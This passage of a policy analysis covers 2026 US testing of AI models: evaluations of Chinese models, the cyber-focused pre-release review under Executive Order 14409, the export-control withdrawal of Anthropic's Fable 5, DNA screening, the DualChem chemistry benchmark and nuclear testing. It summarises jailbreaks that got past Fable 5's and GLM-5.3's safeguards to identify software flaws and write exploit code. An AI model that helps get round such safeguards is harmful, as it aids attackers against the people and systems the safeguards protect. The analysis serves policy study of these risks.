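
The institute chose this setup to test each model as users would get it. That works well for finding out what a criminal could do with each model today, but it is a poor way to tell whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones.

In *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on an exploit-building benchmark, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models that the institutes did not name. Earlier that month, the best American model in the GLM-5.2 assessment had scored 57.2% on the same benchmark. The unnamed models were probably much stronger than that model, but outsiders could not check whether the comparison was fair.

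The evaluation also mixes safety with trade. Adoption has some bearing on safety, since a flaw in a popular model affects more people. Price matters much less to safety, and a Commerce Secretary who promotes American products has an obvious interest in a finding that the Chinese product costs more. The institute acknowledged limits in its cost comparison and called its findings preliminary, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

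Its later results are better evidence against the charge of bias, because some of them favored the Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An office that wanted only to please Lutnick would have had little reason to publish either finding. UK AISI also independently found, as the American testers had, that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

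Even people who accept the measurements disagree about what to do with them. CNAS wants the government to test Chinese models and restrict some uses of them, though it concedes that Americans can inspect open models and run them entirely on American hardware. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so he has a commercial interest in their use.

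### How much the rivalry accounts for

Rivalry with China explains the institute's publications well. In NIST's list of the institute's publications, every evaluation of a particular company's models since the June 2025 renaming covers a Chinese company, with American models included for comparison. The reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after the reported halt in June 2026, so the halt was narrower than news accounts suggested, and Chinese models were the main exception.

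Rivalry also explains the instructions to look for backdoors and foreign influence, which would make little sense without a hostile state. There is little published work on either. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no test for backdoors, and the hijacking tests measure whether an outsider can misdirect an agent, not whether its developer built in a secret way to do so. If the search for backdoors made the institute acceptable, the promise to look for them mattered more than any published results.

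Concern about theft fits the explanation better. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's output. Z.ai did not respond, and the suggestion remains unproven. But officials who fear that China will copy or steal American models, as NSPM-11's drafters did, have a reason to find out how dangerous those models are.

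An administration interested mainly in China also has a practical reason to keep testing American models. The institute can't say that V4 Pro is eight months behind without knowing how capable the best American models are. For the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments, it measured the full abilities of American models by testing them with their filters turned off, which isn't possible with the public versions. Its agreements with American companies therefore helped it study Chinese models.

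This doesn't explain why the institute tests unreleased American models, since a comparison with China can wait until a model is on sale. Those tests also began before Lutnick gave the institute any foreign models to examine, and neither his statement nor the Action Plan makes them depend on the work on adversaries' systems. In November 2026, the institute asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to measuring how much a model helps its user, whichever country the model comes from.

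### Rival states, criminals and terrorists

The word "adversary" obscures this difference. When Lutnick spoke of "adversary AI", he meant a model made by an adversary. In a misuse evaluation, the adversary is the user, who could be an American with an American model. Official texts also group very different users under national security. A rival state has its own experts, laboratories and AI models. Criminals mostly want money and will attack whoever is easiest to rob. Terrorists and lone attackers want to cause harm but often lack the skills to do it.

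Cyber risk involves states, terrorists and criminals, which may be one reason testing for it appeals to so many officials. A state could use AI to attack power grids, and a terrorist might try to. But the published tests fit criminals best. Webcam hijacking and romance fraud are ordinary crimes, and a small, badly defended company is a typical target for extortion.

Chinese models matter here mainly because anyone can use them. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated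 tests. The danger they described came from "malicious actors" in general, and it would be much the same if a company in California had published the weights.

Nuclear weapons are the category that most clearly requires a state's resources. A model might explain part of a bomb's design, but it can't supply enriched uranium or plutonium, and few groups other than governments could produce them. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so a terrorist group is a more plausible user.

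The usual worry about chemical weapons is that a small group would want to use them but lack the chemistry knowledge to make them, whereas states with chemical weapons programs already employ chemists. Official texts nearly always list chemical weapons next to biological ones with no mention of who would use them, and the published findings on Chinese models include no test of whether the models can help make chemical weapons.

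The adversary explanation is weakest for biological weapons. Biden's 2023 definition was about people without expertise, and Trump's Action Plan asked DNA suppliers to verify their customers, a precaution against individuals and small groups. A government with its own virologists doesn't need a chatbot's help or DNA from an American supplier. China matters to this risk mostly when a Chinese company publishes a model that a terrorist could use. Officials can justify testing American models for the same kind of help by citing terrorism alone.

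Chinese researchers test for these dangers too. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses AI models in seven risk areas, including cyber offense and biological and chemical risks.

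## How cyber became the trigger for pre-release review in 2026

For more than a year, the second Trump administration left the testing of new AI models to a small institute that depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. Then, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. By the end of June, Trump had ordered a classified test of models' hacking abilities, the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI was holding back a model at the government's request.

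### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

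The company gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, but outside tests supported much of what it said. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute later used to test Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The institute found that a newer version finished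 in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. As in the Kimi K3 test, the networks had no active defenders.

The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The index mostly measures how well a model can exploit known flaws.

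The evidence on *finding* flaws is weaker. At 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI pointed out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

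Epoch AI published this analysis on 11 June, after Trump signed his order, so officials deciding what to do in April and May had to rely on Anthropic's own account, whatever tests they could run or obtain, and early reports from companies using the model.

### The order Trump nearly signed in May

Anthropic was already talking to US officials about Mythos Preview's abilities when it announced the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says the company had spent the past ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the June order, which puts the start of that work in late April. Anthropic dealt with the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department (including the testing institute) and national security agencies.

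Trump had a similar draft ready but withdrew it on 21 May, according to the opinion site American Courant. David Sacks had objected to a draft, though that doesn't prove he caused the delay. The administration was still divided after Mythos Preview. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", then says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Brennan Center described this as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with risks it could no longer ignore.

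Much of the order is about defense. Trump told agencies to protect their own computers and told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems. He gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The section on new models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to design a review. It would work like this:

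1. The three agencies build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
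4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage could last. The arrangement closely resembles how Anthropic released Mythos Preview, except that the government now helps choose who gets the model first.

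The same section says that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the order | A definition covering several dangers, with a public computing threshold as a stopgap | A classified threshold for cyber capability |
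| What the developer must do | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing; taking part is voluntary |
| What the government can get | Information about the model | Access to the model itself |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Formally, Trump's order requires less of companies than Biden's did, but a company that takes part gives the government more access, because officials can test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the institute this kind of access since 2024, so the bigger change was to bring it into a process that the White House and the NSA help run.

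The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the problem. Collecting details about models and software flaws in government systems could also give attackers a new target. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

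### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release of such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

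At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter applying export controls to both models. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

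The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

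Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. These results come from a company defending its product, but if they are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from it.

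The administration gave a different account. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and said the company's response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both sides could be right, since the official's complaint is about how Anthropic behaved and Anthropic's defense is mostly about how little the jailbreak could do.

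The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and Lutnick cited "significant progress" when he wrote to the company, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

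Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It is hard to call these promises voluntary, because Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

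The dispute also exposed a practical gap, because nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
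- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scoring system like this would have given officials and the company something specific to argue about in June. But companies that write the scale themselves have a reason to make the serious ratings hard to reach.

### The unpublished framework

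The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that an official had confirmed the agencies met their deadline and were discussing next steps.

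The next day, staff from leading technology companies went to the White House to review the policy. Three people familiar with it said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, which made reviewing them less urgent. But a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, while nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. If the aim is to catch dangerous hacking abilities before release, an open model near the threshold therefore needs review more than a closed one does.

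The exemption probably makes little difference to Chinese companies, which were unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA anyway. It matters more to American developers that publish their weights. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), these developers were also largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Smaller competitors have to guess at rules that large companies have read and can prepare for.

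In early September, Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued federal agencies over the secrecy under the Freedom of Information Act. The group reached an agreement with the government that month, but the National Cyber Director's office still withheld the key documents, according to The Information.

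### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Officials maintained that companies were free to refuse, and both the order's text and the law support that position. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not have created a compulsory licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

Critics looked instead at what happened to the companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for their view. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead for a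 broad release.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these events and the export controls created a system that was "voluntary" in name only. Conner argued that no company could ignore a request from officials who had just pulled a competitor's models. He considered the reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order small by comparison.

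The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published much the same conclusion. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is by a writer who had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would lead to compulsory approval. By late June the bigger complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what it took to qualify.

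Fable 5's withdrawal was closer to a product recall than to licensing, because Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to launch on 9 June and the government acted afterward. The withdrawal may also have had little to do with AI policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. GPT-5.6 weakens that explanation, at least as a complete account, because OpenAI was not part of the feud and still had to wait. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay that the government was not singling Anthropic out.

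By July, a leading American company had waited for federal approval before releasing a model, which in practice is licensing. The companies had none of the usual protections of a licensing system, such as published standards, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Two cases in one month are too few to show that officials would treat every later model this way, and the secrecy makes it hard to find out.

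### Criticisms and proposed remedies

Some of the objections came from people who wanted less government. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration with power over a company's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Conner gave an example in which officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the order does not prohibit it.

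Others wanted a stronger and more open system. A writer in War on the Rocks argued that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach was failing, and called for the kind of regulatory body that Trump's order had avoided. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Conner similarly proposed letting a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the decision.

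The most specific criticism of the order's design comes from Mingyan Liu, who objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The order's phrase "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. On any of these readings, the order gives a company no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has made a mistake.

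Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and no financial stake in the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Using the centers would add time and cost, and it would solve only part of the problem. They already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they could catch technical errors more easily than they could resist pressure from their main customer.

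She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A regional power company or hospital network could then check whether it qualified for early access and challenge a refusal. This seems the easiest remedy to adopt, because describing who may use a model for defense doesn't reveal how the government tests it.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that companies know whether their models are subject to review. Biden's 2023 threshold served the same purpose. Computing power is a crude measure of hacking ability, so some models would face an unnecessary review and others might escape one. Companies would still know whether the review applied to them, and officials could adjust the screen as models changed.

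### What moved the administration

The two explanations for the survival of testing, bipartisan concern about cyberattacks and rivalry with China, don't account for the timing of the June order. Both had been present since at least 2025, but Trump had not ordered a review of new models in response to either, or to written warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks, including the one in his own Action Plan. He signed the order eight weeks after Mythos Preview appeared with a list of real flaws that software makers had to fix.

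One case cannot prove that the model caused the change, and the White House may already have been moving toward some kind of review. But the order fits the model closely. It addresses the danger Anthropic had just demonstrated, copies the idea of giving defenders a head start, and gives the Treasury a leading role, which makes sense if officials feared for the banks. The demonstration seems to have moved an administration opposed to AI regulation further than years of predictions had.

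It explains the June withdrawal less well. According to Anthropic, older models could do everything described in the Amazon report, so officials were not responding to a new ability in Fable 5. Mythos Preview had probably made them quicker to react to any sign that someone could misuse a model of its class.

The older explanations better explain the form of the response. The Commerce Department used a power over foreigners to deal with a jailbreak that American criminals could also have used. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, those criminals could have kept their access under the letter. The government already had export controls, and they suited an administration that preferred to describe AI risk as a foreign threat.

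## What happened to biological, chemical and nuclear testing

Trump's June 2026 order set up a review of models' hacking abilities and left out the other dangers that his Action Plan had asked officials to test for. Government documents usually list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the work on each went differently. The government did a good deal about biological weapons, mostly by controlling research and materials, but published little about what AI models could do. The main public result on chemical weapons is a benchmark that a private company released in October 2026. Tests of AI models for nuclear risks stayed almost entirely secret.

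### Dangerous research and synthetic DNA

Much of the biosecurity work came from an order about laboratories, not AI. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in response to an old worry that scientists might make a pathogen more dangerous while studying it and then let it escape. He told the National Institutes of Health and other funders to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" projects, which give a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Funders suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

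A permanent policy followed in July 2026. It bans federal funding for seven types of experiment, including reviving extinct pathogens and making "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. An independent board will review doubtful projects, which funding agencies used to review themselves. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of those supporters, told reporters the policy could turn out too lax or too strict.

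These rules apply to trained scientists with laboratories and grants, whereas misuse evaluations are often about people who have neither, so the rules are weak evidence of concern about AI. They do show that the administration had its own reasons to worry about biology. The May order also included the instruction on DNA screening that the Action Plan took up two months later.

Companies that screen DNA orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The need for screening became obvious in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024, Biden's science office issued a framework telling laboratories with federal life-science funding to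 buy only from suppliers that screen. Trump's May order required agencies to revise or replace that framework by 1 August 2025. The White House promised enforceable screening in the Action Plan nine days before that deadline.

The new US DNA screening policy arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and will not be fully in force until October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The nonprofit, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, considers the policy much stronger than the old one.

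| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from suppliers that screen | Laboratories with federal life-science funding | The same |
| How suppliers show that they screen | They vouch for themselves | They use screening tools that NIST has verified, and NIST tries to get past them |
| Benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use |
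| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening tools also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. For laboratories with federal funding, these rules fulfill the Action Plan's promise not to rely on "voluntary attestation".

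Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that a terrorist could order many pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use.

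The Action Plan had included a partial answer to Esvelt's problem, a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that a company receiving an order for one fragment can't tell whether the customer is buying the rest elsewhere. She proposed a database, run by a third party, that would check for matching fragments without showing any supplier its competitors' orders. She expected it to need money from Congress.

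Money is a problem for the rest of the policy too. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening tools, all "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

The biggest gap is that private laboratories without federal funding can still buy DNA from any supplier. Many suppliers may screen all their customers, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Only Congress can cover the whole market, and a law requiring screening has unusually broad support. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced a Senate bill that would require it of every company selling to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026,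 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

The AI executives were asking for rules on another industry, which would burden them much less than compulsory tests of their own models. The DNA makers' support is more significant because they would have to pay for the screening, although a law would also stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributed the momentum partly to this industry support and partly to agreement between the parties on national security, but listed gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. A House bill introduced on 31 August 2026 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.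 The Nuclear Threat Initiative hopes that Congress will pass a combined version early in the term that begins in January 2027.

### Tests of AI models for biological risk

Screening catches a dangerous design only when someone tries to order the DNA for it. There is much less public evidence that the institute tested whether AI models could help produce such a design. Its GLM-5.2 assessment covered whether the model would answer sensitive biology questions, not whether its answers were accurate, though the institute may have done more in private.

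In her guide, Hopkins advised the institute to concentrate on abilities that could help someone start a pandemic. She argued that dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would be expensive to maintain and could draw attention to less serious risks. Her advice suits an office with a small budget, but under it a clean result would provide little evidence about lesser dangers, such as a toxin that could harm a few people.

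Older tests also become less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer very informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the harder tasks, which in theory matter more to real-world risk. Testers therefore must keep writing hard new questions, and a benchmark a government bought in 2024 may be of little use two years later.

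Biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences, also matter. Hopkins distinguished them from chatbots, which mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, whereas some biological models might help an expert design a worse one. Her example was Evo 2, released in February 2025, which took about 2.25 × 10^24 computing operations to train. That is more than 20 times the reporting threshold Biden had set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Trump had revoked the threshold a month earlier. Hopkins wanted the institute to offer tests to the developers of the few biological models that pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems. Neither the Action Plan nor Lutnick's statement specifically asked the institute to do this.

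### DualChem

The best public evidence that officials did more than name chemical weapons in lists is a project with Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems. Scale signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. When Scale asked which national-security subject to start with, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale released the resulting benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October 2026.

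"Dual-use" information could help with either legitimate research or something harmful. Earlier safety benchmarks often use openly malicious requests, which a model can learn to recognize from the wording. The DualChem questions are the kind a graduate student might ask about a difficult experiment, and nothing in them reveals why the person is asking. Chemistry experts wrote 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules, and reviewers with doctorates checked each one. The institute and other government specialists helped decide what the questions should cover.

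Scale tested more than 30 models. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, reports three main findings:

- *Accuracy.* The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%.
- *Help to people.* Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and about 48% with one.
- *Caution.* Models often recognized that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway. Their ratings of how serious each case was agreed only weakly with those of experts.

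The second finding comes closest to measuring uplift, because it compares people with and without a model. The rise of 16 percentage points is large, and it is a fair estimate of what the models added if the unaided participants had search engines and textbooks. If they had to work from memory, a good reference book might have produced some of the same gain. The participants also already had chemistry training, so their scores can't be used to infer much about people with none.

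Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised by the third. She told FedScoop that she would expect a model to refuse when a question carries high risk and little benefit, and to answer when the reverse is true, but the results showed no such pattern. Developers should worry that the models were poor at identifying which questions were serious, so they can't be relied on to refuse the right ones. The high rate of answers is not a fault in itself, because most people who ask how to purify a compound have an ordinary reason, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists.

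DualChem tests models' chemical knowledge, which is one part of the risk, and whether they notice danger. It does not measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A person who gets a good answer still has to obtain the ingredients, do the work without being hurt or caught, and produce enough to cause harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says an evaluation should identify which of these obstacles a model removes, and for whom.

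Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. This makes the scores a more reliable measure of ability, but it also stops outsiders from judging whether the questions are relevant to weapons. Scale also has a commercial interest. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

The institute had reportedly stopped issuing most of its own public reports by then, so its partner handled the publication. The first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement, and neither Scale nor the institute has said how the government will use it.

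Chemical risk may get less attention because the worst cases are smaller. The damage from a chemical is limited by the amount released, while a pathogen can spread from person to person. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for treating chemistry separately despite this difference, which its author accepted in a reply to a reader. One reason is that many harmful compounds would not normally count as chemical weapons. An office that tests for "chem-bio" risk as one subject could easily spend most of its effort on pandemics.

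### Nuclear and radiological tests

Testing what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons is hard to do in the open because, under the Atomic Energy Act, most information about designing them is classified from the moment it exists. A tester who marked a model's answer as right would be confirming a secret, and even the list of questions could reveal which steps the government considers hardest. The tests therefore need staff with security clearances and a secure place to work. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has both.

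Most public information about this testing comes from AI companies. In the safety document for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic said it relied on the nuclear agency to test its models for nuclear and radiological risks and did not publish the results. In August 2025, the company announced a filter it had built with the agency to tell worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. In early tests, the filter sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time.

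This shows that the partnership continued under Trump and produced something Anthropic could use. The filter's accuracy measures how well the company can spot a suspicious conversation, not how much the model could help a weapons program. One company's account is also not evidence that the agency tests every developer's models.

Radiological weapons get even less separate attention. They involve no nuclear explosion, so the secrecy of bomb designs is a weaker reason for classifying the tests that cover them. Officials still group them with nuclear weapons, and the public knows no more about radiological testing than about nuclear testing.

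### The end of NSM-25

NSM-25, the Biden memorandum that had assigned all this testing, remained in force for more than 16 months under Trump. On 5 June 2026, he replaced it with NSPM-11, which says earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new memorandum mainly as a way to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers.

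One sentence in NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The rest of the public text does not mention testing whether models can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it does cover other kinds of testing. Defense and intelligence officials must write standard methods for testing the AI that national-security agencies use, and plan a test range for it. The Energy Department, the NSA and others must help willing companies protect their models from theft, and this help may include joint red-team exercises.

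These tests check whether the government can trust an AI system or whether a rival can steal it. A misuse evaluation measures what harm a stranger could do with the same model. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, writes that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through NIST, and that Trump was bringing testing inside the security agencies and making it a condition of contracts. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon under Biden, sees more continuity than change in how those agencies are supposed to use AI. Both can be right about AI that the government buys, but neither explains who would now test whether a public chatbot could help someone misuse a pathogen.

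The weapons-related tasks could have moved into the classified annex that Trump ordered, which was due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. Its contents are not public, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. An annex would be a sensible place for instructions on classified nuclear tests, but its existence is weak evidence that it contains them, because NSM-25 also had a classified annex and still set out the testing tasks in public. There would also be little reason to keep the institute's unclassified tests secret.

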